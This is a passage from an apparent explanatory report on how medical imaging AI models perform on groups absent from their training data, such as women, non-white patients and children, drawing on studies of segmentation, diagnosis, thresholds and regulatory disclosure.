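A model can also fail on particular parts of an image. In *A Study of Demographic Bias in CNN-based Brain MR Segmentation*, Ioannou, Chockler and colleagues (2022) examined a network that outlines 78 regions of the brain. They trained it on 140 white people, in five mixes from all men to all women, and tested every version on the same 185 white men and 185 white women. The groups were similar in age, diagnosis and type of scanner. They scored the network's outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between an outline and its reference, divided by the combined size of the two. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

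For women, all-male training gave significantly worse outlines than all-female training in 53 of the 78 regions. For men, all-female training was significantly worse in 36. No region showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. The researchers used a significance threshold of 1% and didn't correct for multiple tests, but chance alone would produce less than one such result across the 78 regions, on average. They averaged over only two training runs for each mix, too few to show much about how the results depend on the random start.

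The effects were small. The largest fall was 0.0395 for women and 0.0406 for men, and most differences in the whole-brain score were not significant. The falls might still matter to a clinic that measures one affected region, because the whole-brain score would not show them.

Ioannou and colleagues also tested these models on Black people, who were absent from the training data. Each of the four groups defined by sex and race had 36 test subjects. The model trained on white women scored up to 0.078 lower in a region for Black women than for white women, and the model trained on white men up to 0.087 lower. These differences are larger than those from swapping the sexes, but they compare two groups under one model. There were too few Black subjects to train a model on them, so the experiment cannot show how much that training would reduce the difference. The reference outlines also came from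 an automatic program, which may be less accurate for some groups.

For Alzheimer's disease, the effect depended on the type of model. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) compared two models for telling patients from healthy people. One was a logistic regression with four inputs: age, the volume inside the skull, and the volumes of two brain structures that Alzheimer's disease affects. The other was a neural network with 337,000 adjustable parameters that used the whole scan. They trained and validated each model on sets of 379 people, 34.1% of whom had the disease, using five different proportions of women and men. Each of the five test sets had 100 people, divided equally by sex and diagnosis.

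Across 125 training runs, the mix of women and men in the training data had no significant effect on the logistic regression. Over 50 runs, it affected the neural network only on a harder task, predicting which of 514 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. On that task, a larger share of women in training raised the AUC for men and the accuracy for both sexes. The network therefore performed better on men when it was trained on fewer of them, the opposite of the expected effect of leaving a group out. On the original task of separating patients from healthy people, none of the effects was significant after correction.

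The logistic regression also had a significantly higher AUC than the neural network on average. This makes its robustness to changes in the sex mix more useful to a clinic, because a model can also be robust by performing equally poorly for everyone.

### Skin lesions and leukaemia

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, show in more detail what happens as a group's share approaches zero. They built training sets in which women made up 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% or 100% of the patients. For each of these seven mixes, they drew five random datasets and trained three kinds of network on each, for a total of 105 experiments. Every training set had about 3,500 images, half of them malignant, and the age distributions of the men and women were balanced. The test set of 1,264 images was balanced too.

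Overall scores were similar, between about 0.79 and 0.85 across the three kinds of network. The standard network had a substantially lower AUC for women than for men when the training data was all male or only 5% female. It did about equally well on both sexes when women made up 50%, 75% or 95% of the data. With all-female training it did better on women, but the gap was smaller than with all-male training. Raumanns and colleagues did not test for significance because they had so few repetitions. *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used five of the mixes and did test for significance. The standard network was significantly worse for women when men dominated the training data, but showed no significant difference between the sexes when the data was balanced.

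The other two kinds of network had a second task. One was trained to predict the patient's sex alongside the diagnosis, and the other was trained to learn features that could not be used to predict sex. In the 2026 study, each performed equally well on men and women after training only on women. The second task probably did not cause this, since every patient in that training data was female and the networks had nothing to learn about sex. When 5% of the training data came from women, the network that predicted sex classified almost every patient as male. A developer who hopes to protect a missing group by adding such a task first needs records from that group.

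The researchers suggest that a larger dataset might have reduced the gap. They contrast their results with those for a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images, which showed no significant difference between the sexes even though most of its training images came from men. But that network's training data still included many women, so the comparison provides little evidence about how a model performs on a group with no training records.

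This design is much harder to carry out with small datasets. *A Study of Age and Sex Bias in Multiple Instance Learning* (Sadafi, Hehr and colleagues, 2023) used blood-cell images from 189 people to distinguish four genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia from healthy blood. The study trained models on five different mixes of men and women, tested them on 23 men and 16 women, and repeated each experiment five times. For one subtype, RUNX1::RUNX1T1, all-male training gave significantly worse results on both sexes, and balanced training gave the best. For another, PML::RARA, a larger share of women in the training data was associated with better results on both sexes.

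The training sets ranged from 61 people in the all-female set to 122 in the balanced one, so the balanced set's advantage may come partly from its size. The average age also rose from 46.8 in the all-male set to 56.7 in the all-female set. With 16 women spread over five categories, one or two patients can change the result for a subtype, even if the researchers retrain the model many times.

Sadafi and colleagues then left out each of five age bands in turn, with 29 to 47 people in each. Models trained without anyone over about 73 were significantly worse at recognising RUNX1::RUNX1T1 in that band than other models were in the younger bands left out of their training. Leaving out the youngest adults coincided with poor results for two other subtypes. The experiment has no comparison model trained with the missing band included, like the one in the bottom row of the hospital's table, so it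 cannot rule out that older patients are harder for any model to classify. The researchers mention that the older patients' samples were of lower quality.

### Models moved between sexes, races, ages and studies

Wang, Erus and colleagues (2023) report the widest set of comparisons, in *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations*. They used brain scans and other data from 15,363 people in 20 studies to diagnose Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia and to estimate a person's age from their brain. For each pair of groups, they trained a model on one group and tested it on the other, then compared it with a model trained on the tested group. Their main models are ensembles of neural networks and different kinds of random forest.

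The next table gives average errors in brain age, in years. WHIMS, CARDIA, SHIP and UK Biobank are separate studies.

| Tested on | Trained on | Error | Error when trained on the tested group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 4.66 | 4.12 |
| Men | Women | 4.69 | 4.35 |
| Black people | White people | 4.84 | 4.90 |
| Asian people | White people | 4.74 | 5.15 |
| White people | Black people | 6.11 | 3.99 |
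| White people | Asian people | 6.24 | 3.99 |
| WHIMS | UK Biobank | 3.12 | 2.67 |
| WHIMS | CARDIA | 15.91 | 2.67 |
| UK Biobank | SHIP | 14.14 | 3.81 |

Leaving out one sex made the models four to seven months less accurate. Where Wang and colleagues report the variation between repeated splits, it is about 0.1 years (just over a month) for models trained on the tested group, so the loss is probably real. It is small compared with the differences between some of the studies.

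The results for race look lopsided because the groups differed so much in size, with 7,133 white people, 899 Black people and 126 Asian people. A model trained on thousands of white people did slightly better on Asian people than a model trained on the few Asian people available. A clinic could use this result to choose between the two models, but it doesn't show how much leaving a group out of training hurts performance, because the training sets differed in size. With 126 people of each race, the result could be different.

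For Alzheimer's disease, the sex of the people in the training data made little difference to diagnosis. On women, models trained on men had an AUC of 0.957, compared with 0.960 for models trained on women. On men, models trained on women had an AUC of 0.943, compared with 0.949 for models trained on men. For schizophrenia, models trained on 638 men did slightly better on women (0.760) than models trained on 381 women (0.740), but models trained on women did considerably worse on men (0.736) than models trained on men (0.811). Training set size may again be part of the reason.

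Age made more difference when the training and test groups were far apart in age. Alzheimer's models trained on people under 65 had an AUC of 0.851 on people over 80, compared with 0.908 for models trained on people over 80. Models trained on people aged 65 to 70 did better than both, with an AUC of 0.944. Neither the under-65 nor the 65-to-70 training set included anyone over 80, so the absence of that group alone cannot explain the difference between their results.

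These figures are all group averages or AUCs, and an AUC is a kind of average over pairs of patients. An average error of 4.66 years for women could therefore hide a small subgroup with much larger errors. Researchers who run exclusion experiments rarely check for this, although they have the labelled records to do so. They could calculate each model's average loss over the worst 5% of the women to see whether the harm from exclusion is concentrated there. The segmentation study's breakdown by brain region comes closest to such a check, but it divides up the brain rather than the patients.

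### Why absence harms some models and not others

The participants' ages help explain the error of 15.91 years in the table. CARDIA participants were between 42 and 61, while those in WHIMS, a study of women, were between 64 and 79, so the CARDIA model's training data included nobody of the ages it was tested on. If its estimates never exceeded 61, it would be wrong by at least 8.6 years on average, because the mean age in WHIMS was 69.6. A model that predicted 70 for everybody in WHIMS would never be wrong by more than 9 years. UK Biobank covers ages 45 to 79, including the whole WHIMS range, and a model trained on it was wrong by only 3.12 years.

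A model can make large errors on a new dataset even if its training data covers the same ages, because other inputs may differ. SHIP's participants were between 21 and 90, which covers every age in UK Biobank, yet a model trained on SHIP had an error of 14.14 years on UK Biobank. SHIP used scanners with a weaker magnetic field. Wang and colleagues consider scanner strength an important reason for such gaps, so a change of scanner can increase error more than leaving one sex out of training.

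*WIDER-FAIR* (2026) also found mostly small effects in face detection. Removing one sex or one ethnic group from training usually changed little, though removing Black faces was the clear exception. A detector only has to find a face, and men's and women's faces presumably share most of what it needs.

Even when the inputs overlap, a sign may indicate different diseases in different groups, or be more common in one group than another. *TableShift* (2023), a set of 15 prediction tasks on tabular data, found that the loss of accuracy on held-out populations was closely related to how much the outcome rate changed. Unlabelled records cannot reveal this change without further assumptions, but an exclusion experiment can, because the outcomes for the missing group are known.

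Petersen and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind for why training on women's scans surprisingly benefits men. Women may show more cognitive decline than men with the same amount of brain damage, which would lead doctors to diagnose them at an earlier stage. Their scans would then contain subtler signs of the disease, which could make them better training examples for recognising it early in anybody. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and do not test it in their experiment.

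A flexible model can fail in more ways outside its training data than a simple one. A logistic regression with four inputs can only change the weight of each input, and if shrinkage of a brain structure means much the same in both sexes, records from either sex will give similar weights. A neural network learns its own features from the whole scan, and some of those may work only for the people in its training data. Wang and colleagues trained Alzheimer's models on Asian people, of whom there were only 28, and tested them on white people. The neural network had an AUC of 0.365, worse than guessing, while the ensemble reached 0.793. For models trained on men and tested on women, the AUCs were much closer, at 0.928 and 0.957.

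Errors in the labels can hide the cost of absence or create a gap that has nothing to do with it. Suppose half of the test patients have a disease and the labels are wrong at random for a share $e$ of them. The measured AUC is then

$$(1-2e)\,\text{AUC} + e$$

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a real loss of 0.05 in AUC appears as 0.04. Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.90 for both sexes, but 5% of the men's test labels are wrong and 15% of the women's. The measured AUCs are 0.86 and 0.78. No change to the training data would close that gap, since the model is already equally good for both.

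Finally, the excluded group may not have been completely absent from training. Many of these networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs that includes both men and women, though this probably teaches a network little about X-rays. The leukaemia study is a clearer case, because the model's first stage had already learned to describe cells from more than 300,000 images in 2,205 blood smears, and the researchers did not remove a sex or an age band from those. Petersen and colleagues note that both of their models relied on brain atlases built from men and women, so even the all-male training data carried some information about women. They think this may have made the effect of the sex mix look smaller than it is, but add that clinics use the same atlases.

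Language models are an extreme example, because they have normally been trained on a great deal of text by and about a group before the experiment holds it out. *PHORECAST* (2025) tests a language model on a demographic group held out of its training records. The test gives useful information about how well the model does without those records, but it doesn't show how the model would do if it had never been trained on any text by or about the group.

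### Absence or physiology

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap in model performance between men and women comes from the training data and how much comes from physical differences. Larrazabal and colleagues give the strongest evidence that the training data causes it. They held the number of images and the number of cases of each disease constant, and found that models performed worse on each sex when it was missing from the training set and recovered when it made up half of the set. Raumanns and colleagues likewise attribute the sex gap in models for skin lesions mainly to imbalance in the training data.

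Balanced training does not always produce equal results. Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, found that a neural network trained on equal numbers of men and women was markedly better at detecting the disease in women. In the segmentation study, the balanced model was significantly worse for women in three regions and for men in none. Even a model trained only on scans of women outlined most regions better in men. For chest X-rays, some researchers had suggested that breast tissue causes unequal results by leaving the lungs underexposed, which makes disease harder to see.

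Weng and colleagues tested that suggestion by cutting off the lower two-fifths of every X-ray, which removed the breasts. Results became slightly worse for both sexes, but the gap remained. They also argue that a physical cause should produce the same gap in every collection, but for pneumothorax, the sex with better results differed between the two collections. When they trained a network on one collection and tested it on the other, a large gap appeared only on the NIH images, whichever collection the network was trained on. This suggests the cause lies in the NIH images or their labels, such as recording quality or how ill the patients were, and adding more women to the training data would not correct it.

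This is good evidence against breast tissue as the main cause, but weaker evidence against physiology in general, because men's and women's chests differ in other ways that cropping doesn't remove. A physical difference could also exist in both collections, with poor labels outweighing it in one of them. Weng and colleagues reject the physical explanation only tentatively and have not identified the factors they think are responsible.

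The age results in the skin-lesion study call for the same caution. The youngest patients had the highest AUC whether the training data was skewed towards young people, old people or neither. The researchers suspect that wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions harder to read in older skin. But the youngest group ran from birth to 50, and its malignant lesions came mostly from people near the top of that range, while its benign ones came from all ages within it. A network could partly separate the two using signs of the skin's age, which would raise the AUC without making the network any better at telling malignant lesions from benign ones in people of the same age.

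The two explanations also conflict less than the dispute suggests. Leaving women out of training can only do harm if their X-rays differ from men's in some way, because otherwise swapping one for the other would change nothing. Larrazabal and colleagues explain their result by structural differences between male and female images. The practical disagreement is about what would help. If the hospital's results for women improve when women replace some of the men in training, it should collect more women's records. If the results stay poor even with a model trained on women alone, it should first check the women's labels and the quality of their measurements, and then ask whether the inputs contain enough information to predict the complication in women.

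## Systems used on people they were not built for

A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it, so it can't find out how training on more women's records would have changed it. It can still test the model on its own patients. Such a test includes conditions that exclusion experiments often leave out, such as the hospital's own scanners, its usual mix of patients and the manufacturer's recommended threshold. The drawback is that several of these may differ at once from the conditions under which the company developed the model.

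Children are a well-documented example, because companies have built most medical imaging tools for adults. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* warns that a hospital treating both children and adults could accidentally run a child's brain scan through a tool built to detect bleeding in adults, and that the result could falsely alarm or reassure the doctors.

### Adult-trained tools tested on children

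Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies that applied tools designed for adults to people under 21 without retraining them. All but two of the studies reported worse performance. These are some of the results:

| Task | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining the lungs on X-rays (Dice coefficient) | 0.954 | Under 2: 0.368; ages 2 to 10: 0.832; ages 11 to 17: 0.938 |
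| Outlining organs on CT scans (Dice coefficient, range across organs) | 0.80–0.92 | Ages 0 to 2: 0.07–0.65 |
| Detecting eight kinds of finding on chest X-rays (accuracy) | 97–99% | Under 18: 87.5% |
| Detecting lung nodules on CT scans (sensitivity) | 68–100% | Ages 12 to 18: 26–39% |

The chest X-ray result shows why a single figure for children is not enough. Children aged 2 or under accounted for 81.5% of the wrong results. When the researchers left out these children and one finding, an enlarged heart, accuracy rose to 96.9%. But the nodule detector did badly in teenagers, so being close to adulthood doesn't guarantee good results.

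How much performance falls also depends on the method. The lung-outlining tool that Candemir and colleagues tested in 2015 fitted stored lung shapes to each new X-ray, and infants' lungs are shaped differently from adults'. Adapting the tool to children raised the score for the under-twos to 0.86. Rajaraman and colleagues (2023) tested neural networks on similar age groups, and their best adult-trained network scored between 0.92 and 0.97. However, in a smaller test with 11 infants, networks trained with adult data scored 0.64 to 0.88, compared with 0.93 for one trained on children's data.

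### Whether the absence of children is the cause

Two of the studies in the review retrained their models with children's scans, which shows how much the lack of those scans had lowered performance. Kumar and colleagues (2024), who produced the organ results in the table, found that models trained on children's scans scored 0.78 to 0.97 across all organs and age groups. Most of the drop in performance for the youngest children therefore came from the training data rather than from limits on what a small child's scan can show.

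Bermudez and colleagues (2020) tested a network that outlines brain regions. It scored 0.82 in children aged 2 to 4 and only 0.715 in adults, so a hospital that compared the two would have seen no problem. After retraining on children, the score for children rose to 0.90. The absence of children had a cost even though the network did better on them than on adults. (The test set was a fifth of 30 children, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.)

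A hospital that can't retrain a product has to compare its performance on children and adults, and other differences between the groups can also affect the results. Hardie and colleagues (2023) found that a neural network detected 95.5% of lung nodules in adults and 53.1% in children. The detection rate of an older system with hand-designed features fell less, from 83.9% to 68.4%. But the nodules averaged 5.4 mm in the children and 11.0 mm in the adults, and small nodules are presumably harder to detect at any age. A fairer test would compare children and adults with nodules of the same size.

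Nodule size also explains part of the poor result for teenagers. When Salman and colleagues (2023) left out nodules too small for the commercial detector's stated limits, its sensitivity rose from 39% to 68% on CT images with 1 mm slices and from 26% to 49% with 3 mm slices. Sensitivity was lower with the thicker slices, so a hospital's scanner settings can also matter a great deal. In Chen and colleagues' (2024) study of head and neck scans, the patient's position mattered much more than age. A commercial tool outlined organs about equally well in children and adults, but its Dice coefficient for some organs fell to between 0.0 and 0.1 when patients lay face down or turned.

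Comparing children of different ages at the same hospital can reduce these problems. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on four collections of adult chest X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart. They tested the networks on healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a hospital in Vietnam. The networks wrongly reported an enlarged heart more often in younger children. The correlation between age and the false positive rate, rescaled for each network, was −0.93.

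The likely cause of that trend is anatomical. A child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so doctors use a higher limit before they call it enlarged, but the networks had learned from adults. Differences between hospitals or in how ill the children were can't easily explain the trend, because all the children were healthy and came from one hospital. Matching the contrast of the children's images to the adults' did not remove the errors.

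### Changing the threshold for children

If a hospital can't retrain a product, it may still be able to change the threshold. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, studied this with Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial tool trained on 262,445 chest X-rays of adults. It has European clearance for people aged 14 and over. The tool gives each possible finding a score from 0 to 100 and reports a positive result at 15, the best threshold for adults. The researchers ran it on X-rays of 958 children at a German hospital, with these results at the adult threshold:

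| | Ages 2 to 6 | Ages 7 to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 509 | 449 |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity | 88.1% | 86.2% |
| Specificity | 74.0% | 90.3% |
| Share of positive results that were correct | 57.0% | 56.8% |

The tool missed a similar share of findings in both groups but raised a false alarm for 26% of the younger children without a finding, compared with about 10% of the older ones. Agarwal and colleagues suggest it may have mistaken the thymus, a gland that is prominent in small children, for an enlarged heart or a mass.

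The bottom row hides the difference because findings were more common in the younger group (about 28% of children, compared with 13% of the older group, judging by the other figures). A hospital that recorded only how often the tool's alarms were right would conclude that the tool worked equally well at both ages.

Raising the threshold to 44.5 increased specificity across all the children from 82.3% to 92.4% and lowered sensitivity from 87.5% to 80.0%. In this group, that meant about 76 fewer false alarms and 15 more children with a missed finding. The researchers chose the threshold using the same children, so it would probably perform somewhat worse on other children.

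Shin and colleagues (2024), whose study is also in the review, adjusted the same product's thresholds for children in South Korea and moved them in the opposite direction. Their thresholds were 14 for consolidation (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material), 11 for a collapsed lung and 6 for fluid around the lungs. Shin and colleagues included infants and set a separate threshold for each finding, while the German threshold covers all findings together, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But they show that a hospital can't simply adopt a threshold set for children elsewhere.

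A new threshold may not be enough. In the South Korean study, the AUC was between 0.973 and 0.996 for every finding, yet the tool detected only half of the collapsed lungs in the youngest children. Lowering the threshold raised the share detected to 60%.

The German study excluded children under two. It also excluded 42 of the original 1,000 X-rays because of problems such as movement or a strongly rotated position. A tool in routine use would have to handle X-rays of restless children as well. Lunit is listed among the authors' affiliations, but according to the paper, the company gave only technical support and had no role in the study's design or analysis.

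### Systems that showed little or no loss

Some adult-trained models work well on children. In *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis*, Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues (2026) tested a model that diagnoses coeliac disease (a reaction to gluten that damages the small intestine) from microscope images of tissue samples. They trained it on images from adults at five British hospitals and tested it on images from 708 children at two others. For the adult results, they left one hospital at a time out of training and tested the model on it, so the results for both adults and children measure performance at hospitals the model had not seen.

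| Patients | With coeliac disease | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 961 | 89.3% (87.2–91.1) | 98.8% | 0.991 |
| Ages 11 to 17 | 50 | 80.0% (67.0–88.8) | 99.0% | 0.990 |
| Ages 6 to 10 | 26 | 76.9% (57.9–89.0) | 95.7% | 0.977 |
| Ages 1 to 5 | 10 | 90.0% (59.6–98.2) | 100% | 0.994 |

The model ranked children in every age band almost as well as adults. Unlike in the X-ray studies, the youngest children did not have the worst results, though only ten of them had the disease. Jaeckle and colleagues think the visible tissue changes are similar enough at all ages for the model to recognise them.

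Sensitivity was lower in children, at 80.2% overall, so the model missed about 17 of the 86 with coeliac disease. These misses may matter less in practice, because the model is meant to give doctors a probability rather than a yes-or-no answer. Every child it missed had an estimated probability between 10% and 50%, which it would report as intermediate.

The model also made no mistakes in the 467 children for whom it was most confident. But the interval for its sensitivity in this group runs from 75.8% to 100%, which implies that only about 12 of them had coeliac disease. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can rule out the disease in many children, and much weaker evidence that it never confidently misses a case.

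Jaeckle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of age, because the children also came from different hospitals and laboratories than the adults. Three of the researchers own shares in Lyzeum, a company listed among the team's affiliations.

The best-known example of a product that showed no disadvantage by sex is Moleanalyzer Pro, a commercial skin cancer classifier. Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2022) tested it on 773 images from women and 776 from men in *Does sex matter?*. Sensitivity was 87.0% for women and 87.1% for men, and the AUC was 0.984 for women and 0.979 for men, a non-significant difference. Specificity was 98.7% for women and 96.9% for men, so men had more than twice the rate of false alarms, although the confidence intervals for specificity overlap slightly.

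Raumanns and colleagues contrasted their own results with this commercial network's. They describe its training data as mostly male, but Sies and colleagues counted images in the open-access collections widely used to train such networks and found that 40% came from women. That count doesn't show which images the manufacturer used, so the product's training data could have been 40% female, balanced or mostly female.

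### When fairness does not carry over to a new hospital

A hospital may also buy a model that its developer has already adjusted to treat groups equally. In the earlier example with bell-shaped scores, women without the condition scored 20 on average and men 30, and a lower threshold for women gave both sexes a false positive rate of 16%. Suppose that at another hospital, different equipment raises the women's average to 25 and leaves the men's unchanged. With the same thresholds, the false positive rate rises to 31% for women and stays at 16% for men, so the adjustment no longer makes the rates equal.

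Neural networks can infer characteristics such as sex and race from a chest X-ray and may use them as shortcuts to predict disease. For instance, if older patients at one hospital have a disease more often, signs of age help to predict it there, but relying on them may cause errors at a hospital where the disease is equally common at all ages. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied such shortcuts in chest X-rays from six datasets around the world, and in skin and eye images. They found that models that were fair on their original data were not reliably fair on data from new sites.

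Raumanns and colleagues found the same kind of instability in 2026, when they tested their skin-lesion networks on two outside collections. Both the networks' performance and the pattern of differences between groups changed. One collection has 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil, about 71% of them showing malignant lesions. The other has 1,011 images from Italy, taken with the magnifying instrument that dermatologists use, about 29% of them showing malignant lesions. The country, the camera and the share of malignant lesions all change at once, so a new gap between men and women could come from any of them, and it is hard to tell which.

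Petersen (2023) writes in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that current research most lacks work on finding the causes of such gaps. Measurements can be noisier in one group, as with abdominal ultrasound in obese patients, or important information may be missing more often for one group. He recommends that testers rule out faulty labels and biased patient selection before asking whether the training data, model design or task difficulty is responsible.

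### Why nobody may know whether a group was absent

To tell whether the training data is the cause, a hospital needs to know what was in it. In the United States, it can start with the documents that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes when it authorises a device. Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, read these documents for 876 devices authorised up to March 2024. The labels of 149 devices explicitly included children. According to the documents, 28 of these were tested on data that included children and 22 on data from adults only. For the other 99, the documents did not make clear whether the test data included children.

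These numbers describe the data used for testing, so they don't show whether a device's training data included children. For 74% of all 876 devices, it was impossible to tell whether even the test data included children.

A later count is much lower, mostly because it uses a narrower definition. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, examined 952 entries in the FDA's list and found 42, or 4.4%, with labels that specified ages below 18. Five devices were exclusively for children. Another 102 entries had general labels such as "all ages", and including them raises the share to about 15%, close to the 17% that Brewster and colleagues found. The labels of 565 devices did not mention age.

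Information about patients' ages is often lost before a company starts to build a product. Erdman and colleagues reviewed 180 public collections of medical images, and only 117 had enough information to estimate how many patients were children. In those, children made up 0.9% of patients, although they account for about 4% of imaging examinations in seven US healthcare systems. Sixteen collections reused images from older ones, and half of those sixteen left out patients' ages that the originals had recorded. Developers who train on a collection without ages can't say whether it includes children, even if they want to disclose it.

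It is harder to trace whether a group was in the training data of a large general-purpose model. MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, was trained on almost 1.6 million images and outlines from 26 public collections, with no information about the distribution of ages. Erdman and colleagues estimate that 14 of the 8,508 patients were children. The first stage of the coeliac model is hibou-b, an existing model of tissue images that may also have been trained on images from children. The training data for one of the "adult" pneumonia models in the review by Laborie and colleagues also included some children (less than 5%).

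If a hospital doesn't know whether a product was trained on small children's records, it can't fully interpret its own results. If the product works well on three-year-olds, it may have generalised from adults or already learned from small children, and only generalising from adults would suggest that it might also work for another missing group. If the product works badly, the hospital can't tell whether the company should add children's records or already has plenty.

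### What regulators require

US rules do little to reduce the uncertainty. According to Brewster and colleagues, the FDA requires clinical validation, but manufacturers don't have to specify whether it included children, and labels don't have to give standard information about the ages a device was developed for. Zapotoczny and colleagues add that the federal labelling rules for devices, unlike those for drugs, contain no instructions about age. These rules therefore don't require manufacturers to report either the average or the worst-case error for children.

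The word "paediatric" can mislead, because the FDA counts everyone under 22 as paediatric when it regulates devices. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 116 devices whose labels included people under 22, but 74 of them were only for people aged 18 or over. A device can therefore be described as suitable for paediatric patients without being labelled for two-year-olds.

Europe's medical device regulation was not written with AI in mind and has no specific requirements for it, according to *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a set of recommendations by the European Society of Radiology. The society says the newer EU AI Act is not necessarily clearer, and hopes guidelines will settle which radiology software the Act treats as "high-risk". Software providers are legally responsible for monitoring their products after sale. In a survey by the society, only 29% of respondents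 who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the device regulation and these monitoring duties.

*Ethical considerations in AI for child health* advises doctors to check a US device's stated indications and authorisation summary before using it on children, or to ask the vendor. This is a sensible first step, but for most devices the summary lacks information about use in children. The hospital then has to collect labelled records from the children it treats, test the device on those records at the threshold it intends to use, and report the results in narrow age bands, with the under-twos separate.
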